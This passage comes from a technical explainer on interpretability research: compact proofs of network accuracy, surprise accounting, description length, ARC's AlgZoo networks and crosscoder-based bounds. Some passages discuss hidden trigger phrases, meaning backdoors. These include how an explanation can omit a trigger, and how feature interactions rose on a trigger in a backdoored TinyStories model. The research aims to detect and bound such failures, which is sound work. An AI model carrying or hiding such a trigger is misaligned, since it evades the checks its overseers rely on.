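A heuristic explanation supports a best estimate of average behavior over a specified input distribution. Wu and colleagues can write down their distribution exactly, but nobody can do that for the prompts a chatbot will receive. A developer would have to approximate that distribution from samples, and errors in the approximation would carry over into the estimate.

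The estimate also depends on how thoroughly people searched for the structure behind it. For common behaviors, a developer can check the search by sampling, since a persistent gap between the estimate and the measured rate means that the explanation has missed something. But no feasible number of samples would reveal that a failure rate estimated at 10⁻¹⁸ is really 10⁻¹², so the developer has to rely on how hard people looked for a common cause. Because valid arguments can push an estimate in the wrong direction, it also matters whether any of those people were trying to show that the estimate was too low.

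## Compact proofs

A *compact proof* is a formal proof of a bound on a network's behavior that takes much less computation to check than running the network on every possible input. Unlike a heuristic estimate, the bound holds even if researchers have missed some structure in the network.

Gross and colleagues make such a proof from a program and a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any weights at all,

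number the program returns ≤ the network's average score

The score can be any measure of performance, and in the study it is accuracy. Running the program on a network gives a proved lower bound on that network's score. The argument is much shorter than the list of weights, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the amount of computation needed to run the program. This length doesn't include the time researchers spend finding the proof.

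Some valid programs require no understanding of the network. A program that always returns 0% is valid but vacuous. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but uses the most compute. A program can also run the network on half the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which gives a bound of 50% for a perfect network with half the compute. An explanation is useful if it lets someone write a program that gives a higher bound with the same compute, or the same bound with less.

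The program can use an explanation but can't assume it is correct, because the argument has to hold for every set of weights, including those the explanation doesn't fit. A false explanation therefore leads to a low bound that is still valid. With an illustrative circuit or a heuristic explanation, a mistake about the mechanism can make the conclusion false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations produced by other methods, and counts both accuracy and simplicity.

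### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no multilayer perceptron. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to test them all, and the transformers got 99.92% of them right on average.

The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only about 0.01% of random lists consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the list and a direct path from the last number to the output have small effects.

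The first compact proof replaces each list with simpler ones. In the list 12, 40, 7, 25, the largest number is 40, and the last number, 25, matters too because the network gives its answer at that position. Simplified versions keep both and use at most one other number, as in 12, 40, 12, 25 or 7, 40, 7, 25. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on every simplified version of a list, it is also right on the list itself. Each case is therefore defined by the largest number, the last number and one other. The second-largest number is usually the third number most likely to cause a wrong answer, since it draws the most attention away from the largest. The program also assumes the worst possible order.

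The number of cases now scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Jason Gross, who led the study, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that the only insight the proof requires is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as an error term.

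The other 100 proof strategies need even less computation, because the program checks pairs of numbers instead of triples. They rely on numbers well below the largest having little effect on the answer. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points. A smaller number could raise a wrong answer's score by about 43 points if it received as much attention as the largest. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention, so it adds about 13 points, which may be enough to cause an error. A number three below adds about 1.1 points, and one four below adds about 0.3.

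The prover can therefore choose a gap, usually between 1 and 5, and treat every number at least that far below the largest as if it were the most harmful one. The program counts a list as wrong if another number falls inside the gap, which happens in about 6.9% of lists. A naive search for the best gaps takes longer than brute force, but the proof only has to store the gaps and check them.

Checking pairs gives a loose bound when two contributions depend on the same number. Suppose one contribution is +5 when the largest number is even and −5 when it is odd, and another is the reverse. They always cancel, but adding the worst value of each gives −10, which can never occur. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the first contribution over everything except the shared number and adding that average to the second contribution before finding the worst case. They then bound the rest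 of the first contribution separately. This raised their best bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy | Lists without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) | 13,000 (all wrong) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 787,000 |
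| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% | 5.5 million |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on what the simplification omits | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 11.5 million |
| The same, with a cheap bound on the direct path too | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 12.0 million |

The last four proofs take about the same amount of computation to check here because the networks are so small, but that amount grows at different rates as networks get larger. In the last two, the work of checking attention grows only in proportion to the number of weights involved, which would matter a great deal for a larger network.

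The cubic proof also works for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, then used the same strategy to prove average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of 20 would take an estimated 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3.

### What a 95% bound covers

The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 of the 16.8 million lists without a guarantee. On average the networks get only about 13,000 lists wrong, so they answer nearly all of the uncertified lists correctly. The program bounds each group of lists separately, so anyone who runs it can find out which groups it failed to certify, which isn't possible from the 95.3% figure alone.

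The guarantee for a certified group is worst-case, since it covers every list in the group. The proof is therefore easy to adapt to a different input distribution by changing how much each group counts toward the average, but the new bound may be much worse. If users sent only lists from uncertified groups, the proved accuracy would be 0%, even if the network answered nearly all of them correctly.

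Gross and colleagues could do this because they knew every possible input in advance. The guarantee also has a gap. The argument treats the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the team left bounding the rounding error for later. Gross told Filan that the argument exists on paper, although someone could write it in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step.

### Structureless noise

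The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% in the table comes from *structureless noise*, small leftover patterns in the weights that seem to do nothing but take a lot of computation to prove harmless.

A 64 × 64 table of scores determines where the head attends. It has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to, and it is the product of four weight matrices. The table is a sum of patterns, each formed by multiplying one value per row by one value per column. Each pattern's *singular value* measures its size. In the main network, the first singular value is about 7,440 and the second is under 15. In the first pattern, a number's score depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number. The researchers had already described this mechanism.

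The prover can use the largest patterns exactly but still has to show that the leftovers are harmless. When Gross and colleagues removed the largest patterns from each of the four matrices, the leftovers looked like random numbers. They then had to bound how much the product of these leftovers could favor one number over another.

| How the program bounds the leftovers | Largest difference it must allow for |
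|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them in pairs, then bound the product of the pairs | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 |
| Bound each multiplication in turn without carrying it out | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

Increasing a number by one adds about 7 to the attention score, so the true effect of the leftovers is about a quarter of a step. With a bound of 97, the prover must allow for leftovers that make a number look about 14 steps larger than it is. The 31.6% result uses this bound, which lowers the proved accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

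The methods that need little compute all assume that the small errors in one matrix line up as badly as possible with the errors in the next. Proving a tighter bound requires a reason why the errors mostly cancel, and there may not be one. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks no short description explains why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

For this network, the prover could multiply the matrices. Gross told Filan that this would be feasible even in large networks if nothing came between the matrices. But most networks have nonlinear steps between them, and the prover has to consider every way those steps could interact, which amounts to running the network on every input. He compared the task to completely explaining how a person grows, which would require describing the growth processes and also showing that no molecule in the body acts like a deadly poison.

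### Combining rearrangements

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks with one hidden layer. Each network takes two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

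Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron responds the same way to every rearrangement in a family, called a coset, and uses this to favor some answers over others.

Wu and colleagues concluded that each team had seen part of the mechanism. In a typical case, the weights encode five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the five objects shuffles these points. Each neuron handles one pairing of the points. If all 25 pairings are present, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer. In that case, an idealized version of the network treats all 14,400 inputs alike, so a single run is enough to check them all.

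The program builds the idealized network from the real one and measures the right answer's lead. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this bound, the real network must be right.

The team trained 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but its lower bound was 0% for most of the others, although brute force gave an average accuracy of 100%. A program based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% for every network, because the idealized network's lead was always too small to outweigh the possible error.

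When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many did not fit their explanation. Some lacked certain pairings, and in others a quantity varied between pairings when it should have been constant. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

Stander and colleagues had found no evidence against the coset explanation in intervention tests, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than passing such tests, though a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one, because the researcher may have turned a good explanation into a needlessly pessimistic program.

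### Opening up a perceptron

Gross and colleagues' Max-of-K networks, which find the largest number, have no perceptron. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a perceptron in a network that adds two numbers modulo 59. Sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had found that the network places each number on a circle and averages the two positions. The average points halfway between them, so the perceptron has to double the average's angle to get the sum. The researchers had confirmed that the perceptron does this by running it on every input, but had not explained how.

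Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. If s is the angle of the true sum and t is the angle of a candidate answer, then over a full circle

∫ ReLU[cos(s/2 + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t)

which is largest when the candidate is correct. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and φ is the point where it samples the curve. The formula requires the angle in a neuron's output weights to be twice the angle in its input weights, and in the trained network it almost exactly is.

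Since the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, the width of each rectangle limits its error. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons and requires no test inputs. For the four main frequencies at which the network represents numbers, the proved upper bounds on relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, where a bound of 1 would be vacuous. The actual relative errors were between 0.03 and 0.05.

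These figures bound the error in the neurons' approximation of the integral, not the network's accuracy. They cover only part of the perceptron's computation, with the simpler linear part handled separately. They are loose for much the same reason as the attention bounds. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so overestimates partly cancel underestimates, but Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to prove how much they cancel.

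The analysis also explained how the model handles two numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, which the earlier account had missed. The average of two such numbers lies close to the center, so the signal for the right answer almost disappears. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, and that it supports the right answer in exactly these cases.

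### Removing the noise or accepting weaker claims

One way to deal with structureless noise is to change the network. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress weights that do nothing, so that the prover has less to bound. The resulting proof covers the fine-tuned network but not the original, so the developer must release the fine-tuned version for the proof to apply to the network people use. The tuning must also not damage abilities that matter.

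Fine-tuning can't simply remove noise that comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere. A network that stores many features in one set of activations relies on their directions being almost perpendicular to limit interference. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular, but checking them all means comparing every pair. Gross would replace the random directions with a systematic arrangement whose overlaps are easy to bound. A similar approach might work for other things that a network gets right only on average.

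Filan suggested checking a random sample of the entries in a leftover product and inferring that the rest are small. Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for someone to work on it. He did not yet know how to combine such checks when several paths through the network share the same matrices. Like a sample of prompts, a sample of entries could miss the few that cause a rare failure.

ARC, which funded the Max-of-K study, considers proof too strict for large networks and works on heuristic explanations instead. Gross and colleagues list average-case heuristic guarantees as a possible remedy for compounding noise, though this would give up the proved bound.

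Gross has been more hopeful about proof. When Filan asked whether scaling it up seemed hopeless, Gross named randomness as the biggest problem but said he had not yet hit anything that looked like a "fundamental total obstacle". He also said existing interpretability techniques are nowhere close to showing for certain that a network will never do something dangerous. His optimism depends on being able to reshape networks until their noise is provably harmless, which he described as work still in progress.

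Even with the noise under control, researchers still have to write the proofs, which they have so far done by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models and explores deriving the proofs from a sparse autoencoder that spans several layers.

Gross also sees a way to combine the two approaches, though he says ARC does not view its own work this way. The prover would handle the structured parts of a network formally and use heuristic or sampling arguments for the rest. Someone who trusted the result would need to worry only about the parts without a formal proof, but those parts could contain a hidden trigger.

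## Compression as a measure of understanding

Running a Max-of-K network on every list gives its exact accuracy but shows nothing about how it works. The cubic proof needs roughly four million times less computation because it uses a fact about the network's mechanism.

An argument can validly cover many inputs in one step only if the network treats them alike in whatever respect matters. If a network handled every input in its own way, a proof would have to check each one. Gross told Filan that networks don't treat every input as a special case, which is why they generalize and why proofs about them can be compact. He called finding a reasonably short proof "understanding-complete", meaning that it requires understanding the network.

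Gross and colleagues tested this by estimating how many separate values each kind of proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs 4,000 to 8,000. These estimates fit the claim, but the team already knew the mechanism and designed the proofs around it, so the pattern might be weaker for proofs found another way.

The proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A transcoder can be larger than the perceptron it imitates, but if only a few of its features are active on each input, there is less computation to check.

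### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC proposes a measure called *surprise accounting*, which also works for explanations that prove nothing. It asks how surprising a behavior still is once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The first term measures, in bits, how much about the network had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold.

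ARC's example is a circuit with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. Its top half combines them in pairs through seven AND or OR gates until one value remains, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The bottom half combines the same inputs in this way but with different gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
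|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could just as easily have been FALSE, so each of the 256 TRUEs carries one bit.

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. If we know that the final gate is an OR, each TRUE carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND.

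The next step compares each wire in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate, so the two halves start with opposite values. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Roughly, a gate and its counterpart preserve the opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR, and destroy it if they are the same kind. The explanation does not yet include a pattern in the gates, so it treats both cases as equally likely, and the correlation between the halves weakens from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The chance that the final gate outputs TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. Describing the 15 pairs adds 15 bits and saves 15.08, so the total barely changes.

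Finally, every AND in the top half has an OR in the same place in the bottom half, and vice versa. Stating this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. This means one of the two is always TRUE, so their OR is too. Adding this observation makes the explanation a proof, which leaves no surprise.

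The first observation alone does not help prove a bound, since both inputs to the OR might be FALSE. Under surprise accounting, however, the same observation explains more than half of the 256 bits.

### When to stop looking

To judge whether an explanation shorter than 23 bits is likely to exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the *bits of optimization*, which measure how much selection went into producing the behavior. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the halves with an OR. If every gate and wire had been chosen by coin flip, 23 flips would have had to land a particular way, which happens about once in 8.4 million tries. The total surprise is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

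Picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies at most 10 bits of optimization. Training applies an unknown amount, but no more than the number of bits needed to store the weights. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of tiny trained networks, defines "full understanding" as a total surprise no larger than the bits of optimization. For a network with ten weights, the researchers reached a total surprise of about 40 bits, which they judged a plausible match for the bits of optimization. By then ARC was focusing on matching the accuracy of sampling, which it generally considers easier than full understanding.

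The bit counts also depend on which networks someone considers possible. Replying to a reader, the ARC researcher who presented the example agreed that the OR gate takes one bit to specify only because the calculation considers just AND and OR gates. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits. The researcher called the choice somewhat arbitrary and said that the underlying problem remained unsolved.

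### Minimum description length

*Minimum description length* (MDL) is an older principle for choosing between models of a dataset. The best model M of data D is the one that minimizes

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to recover the data exactly once the model is known.

Surprise accounting has the same two-part form as MDL, but it assesses explanations of why a circuit produces its outputs. For the 256 outputs of ARC's circuit, MDL would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This circuit is a perfect and very short description of the outputs, but it doesn't explain why ARC's arrangement of gates produces them.

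*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) adapts minimum description length to explain mechanisms, treating the network's behavior as the data and the interpretation as the model. Because researchers know the weights exactly, they can fix a tolerance for error and look for the simplest interpretation within it, instead of trading accuracy against length as they would with noisy data. The interpretation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it explains, which rules out the circuit that always outputs TRUE.

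One example of the bookkeeping uses a small classifier that turns 64 input values into scores for two animals and two colors. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram counts as 16.

| Way of drawing the classifier | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box that does everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and color boxes that both read a shared box | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
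| The same, but the color box no longer reads the shared box | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The shortest description also shows that the network computes animal and color separately. But a short description can have parts that are hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a second measure, interpretation complexity, which depends on the reader. A shorter decomposition is a better explanation only if the bits it saves outweigh any increase in interpretation complexity. Interpretation complexity is hard to measure, so they suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to forms people tend to find readable, such as sparse ones. Their guarantee that shorter means clearer holds only if ranking decompositions by their length in this code gives the same order as ranking them by how hard they are for people to understand.

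| Measure | What it counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Proof length and tightness | Computation needed to check the proof, and how close the bound is to the truth | The cost of finding the proof, and structure that seems real but that nobody can prove |
| Surprise accounting | Choices that had to turn out right, and the surprise that remains | Whether a person can follow the explanation |
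| Minimum description length | Bits for the description, and bits to correct it | The computation needed to use the description, and, in its basic form, the mechanism |

### Simplicity and other virtues

A compressed file is shorter than the original, but having it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept this objection and conclude that explanations are the kind of compression that helps someone understand. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that file compression depends on structure, so it reflects some sensitivity to the text. On this view, it matters which structure the compression captures, such as patterns among the words or facts about the world the words describe.

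In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three measures of it, the number of things the explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can give different results. By the first, a sparse autoencoder that uses one active feature is equally simple whether it has a thousand features or a million, but naming that feature takes about 10 bits with a thousand and 20 with a million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring autoencoders in bits solved several problems, including the tendency of larger ones to split a single feature into many.

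They consider two other qualities as important as simplicity. An explanation is *fruitful* if it predicts observations that were not available when it was proposed. It is *hard to vary* if changing any part makes it worse. A Greek myth explains winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but a different goddess with a different grief would explain it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped out like this, and it also predicts that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. Autoencoder features that help reconstruct a network's activations but have little effect on its output are closer to the myth, because a researcher could vary them without changing the output much.

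Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly on these virtues, but they base the ratings on judgment guided by a rubric, not on experimental evidence that explanations with these virtues predict networks better. Fruitfulness is the virtue closest to what a safety argument needs, and compression does not guarantee it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a network has memorized 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts. With no explanation, its answers carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A lookup table takes 1,000 bits to write down and leaves no surprise, so it saves nothing. ARC would still accept the table as good enough, provided that no explanation has a lower total of length plus remaining surprise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who link understanding to compression, would say that data without regularities contains nothing to comprehend. If the facts instead recorded whether each number from 1 to 1,000 is even, both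 groups would prefer a one-line rule. For a safety argument, it matters whether the network itself learned the rule or the table, because the two may give different answers for 1,002.

A proof can also be quick to check but very slow to find. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes seconds, however long someone spent looking for the factors. Gross counts only the computation needed to check a proof, not the work of finding it, which includes studying the network and training any tools. In one approach he described to Filan, finding the proof involves running the whole dataset through the model and recording every activation. By Gross's measure, the finished proof still shows understanding, even if a machine found it and nobody has read it. He sees this as an advantage for automated interpretability, because a proof can be graded by its length and tightness, while it is hard to know how far to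 trust an AI system's verbal label for a neuron. A developer still has to do the work of finding the proof before a release.

The third case is an explanation as large as the network. The simplest example is a list of every step the network computes on a given input. The list proves what the output is, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept it as a valid mechanistic explanation, but not a good one, because it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. ARC's explanations may also be about as long as the network's list of weights, but each would cover a whole input distribution. ARC would count such an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise were low enough, even if no person could read it. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

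Gauderis and colleagues would assign such an explanation a high interpretation cost. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that even a compressed explanation is of little use if people have to work through all of it to answer one question. They also warn that a network might rely on *alien concepts*, which people could never grasp. Interpretability research assumes that few important concepts are like this, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for this assumption.

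### What compression adds to a safety argument

Compression matters because nobody can run a large network on every input, so a proof that covers every input has to be short enough to check. A long valid proof is still as trustworthy as a short one.

Compression also discourages researchers from adding pieces to an explanation until it fits. Redwood Research could not tell from its scores whether a more specific hypothesis about induction heads was better despite a slightly lower loss recovered. A measure in bits would penalize each hypothesis for its details and for what it left unexplained, though the result would depend on the choice of reference class.

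A short explanation can sometimes support a stronger conclusion than the test results alone. When a reader asked ARC how surprise accounting would work if nobody knows whether a model always behaves well, an ARC researcher suggested estimating from samples that bad behavior is rare, finding the best explanation for that, and seeing what it implies. For the Boolean circuit, someone who knew only that the output was TRUE on at least 99% of inputs would probably still arrive at the 23-bit explanation, which shows that the output is always TRUE.

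This works because the explanation accounts for every gate. Suppose someone adds a few gates that make the circuit output FALSE on just one of the 256 inputs. A tester who tries 100 different inputs has a 61% chance of missing it. In that case, the 23-bit explanation would fit everything the tester saw, and its statements about the original gates would still be true, but it would be wrong about the circuit because it leaves out the new gates.

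In a large network, the measure gives little reason to look for such a branch. A trigger of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 156 bits to specify, a negligible addition to an explanation of billions of bits. If the explanation only has to match the network's average behavior within some tolerance, it can omit the trigger without penalty. The ARC researcher suggested starting with an explanation of the model's overall loss and then adjusting it to concentrate on rare events. The group was considering measures other than surprise accounting for that step.

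## From toy networks to frontier models

In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo as a set of test cases for anyone who hopes to understand language models completely. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and learn tasks that language models can easily do. ARC's researchers think explaining a network with a few hundred weights will have to become easy before people can explain one with billions.

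The researchers have spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few internal values, called the *hidden state*, after each one.

| Weights | Hidden values | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
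| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

### Ten weights

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The trained network is easiest to follow through a perfect version that ARC's researchers built by hand after their analysis. Its two hidden values, p and q, start at 0. When the network reads a number x, it computes

new p = ReLU(x − p + q)

new q = ReLU(−x + p − q)

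After reading 3, the network has p = 3 and q = 0. It then reads 5, which gives p = 2 and q = 0. The first position's score is p − q = 2 and the second's is q − p = −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any two numbers x₀ and x₁, the second position's score minus the first's is 2(x₀ − x₁), which is positive exactly when the second number is smaller.

The trained network's weights follow the same pattern of signs but have different sizes. Its second position leads by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the (x₀, x₁) plane the input is in. To show that the network is always right in four of these regions, ARC's researchers only had to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, and there a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048.

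This mismatch changes the slope of the boundary where the network changes its answer. The slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, which tilts the boundary by about 1/4,096 radians. Counting both slices, the network is wrong across a total angle of about 1/2,048 radians out of 2π. The inputs are Gaussian, so every direction is equally likely, and the error rate is about 1 in 13,000. Running the network gives nearly the same figure but takes tens of thousands of samples.

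The 40 bits of surprise come from three kinds of checks. The researchers checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), compared the coefficients in four regions (4 bits), and found two near-equalities that each hold to one part in 2,048 (22 bits).

### Where the analysis stalls

Checking regions one by one does not scale, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries that let them treat several regions as one. The resulting estimates of the network's accuracy are about as good as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. The researchers are less sure they fully understand this network, but they learned enough to build a 99.99% accurate version by hand.

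For the network with 432 weights, they looked for hidden values with a recognizable meaning. Two of these, here called A and B, are almost independent of the rest and follow approximately these rules:

new A = A + B

new B = ReLU(x − A − B)

If the network reads 3, 1 and 5, then A takes the values 0, 3, 3 and B takes the values 3, 0, 2. Their sum at each step, 3, 3, 5, is the largest number read so far. Another hidden value records how far the latest number falls below this maximum. Two more hidden values do the same but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Such values are useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. ARC's researchers hand-built a network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

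The hand-built network needs 22 hidden values, while the trained one has only 16, so it can't work in quite the same way. ARC's researchers have explained five of the 16. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and nobody has matched them to parts of the hand-built network. The rules for A and B are also approximate, and the researchers have not tracked how the errors build up. As a result, they can't deduce from their explanation that the network is right 95.3% of the time.

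ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this accuracy from the weights as efficiently as sampling does, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough. People who took up the challenge have found that nearly every hidden value matters and that the hidden state seems to encode positions as a rotating pattern. They learned much of this by running the network and measuring correlations, whereas ARC wants an estimate that deduces the correlations from the weights. ARC's 2026 estimator for wide random networks does not cover trained ones.

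Researchers have proved useful results about larger networks than these, including the Max-of-K transformers. But a proof that a network is at least 95% accurate can treat much of the network as worst-case error, while full understanding, in ARC's sense, must account for all of it.

### From learned features to proofs

Nobody can work out a language model's hidden values one at a time by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how a proof could start from automatically learned features instead. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that reads a network's activations at many layers, turns them into one shared list of features, and reconstructs each layer's activations from that list.

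Let aₗ be the network's activations after layer l, rₗ the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, and fₗ the computation that layer l performs. The proof needs a bound εₗ on the distance between aₗ and rₗ. Going by way of fₗ(rₗ₋₁), which is what the layer would produce from the previous reconstruction, gives

|aₗ − rₗ| ≤ |fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(rₗ₋₁)| + |fₗ(rₗ₋₁) − rₗ|

The first term on the right is the old error after passing through the layer. A layer's *Lipschitz constant* K is the most by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs, so this term is at most Kₗεₗ₋₁. The second term is the new error tₗ that the layer introduces. Therefore

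εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ

The prover applies this rule layer by layer. The model's loss is then at most the final ε plus the distance between the last reconstruction and the right answer, which is easy to compute.

Suppose the first reconstruction is exact and each layer adds a new error of 0.1. The bound then depends almost entirely on K.

| K in every layer | After 1 layer | After 10 layers | After 30 layers |
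|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 102 | 107 million |

A better crosscoder doesn't help much when K is 2. Making every new error ten times smaller makes the final bound ten times smaller, but three or four more layers would cancel the gain. Small values of K are hard to prove because each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input, so the simplest bound on K is 1 plus a bound for the part it adds. The real error probably grows much more slowly than the bound, since it would have to point in the worst direction at every layer to reach it. Proving that it doesn't runs into the same difficulty that structureless noise causes in compact proofs.

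The new error in each layer comes partly from interactions between features. If one feature contributes +3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, together they give ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but handled separately they give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Checking every combination of features would take exponentially long, so the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error, which here is at most 2.

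A test of this approach used TinyStories-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the total input at a typical neuron. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error.

Even so, the resulting bounds are non-vacuous only for a single multilayer perceptron layer. For the full model, the errors are too large for the proof to guarantee anything. The researchers have also not worked out the full interaction terms for attention or for the steps that normalize activations. The reconstructions also get worse with depth. Substituting the crosscoder's reconstruction into the model recovered over 90% of the loss at the first layer but only 13% at the last.

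They found one use for the interactions that doesn't require a proof. In a version of the model with a hidden trigger phrase, features interacted more on the trigger and on some of the malicious output than on most other text, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on the trigger. These stronger interactions could help detect a trigger, but they don't bound how often one might occur.

### Training networks with mostly zero weights

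A developer could train a network that is easier to explain instead of trying to explain an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and a researcher can hope to follow them all.

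Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it well with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

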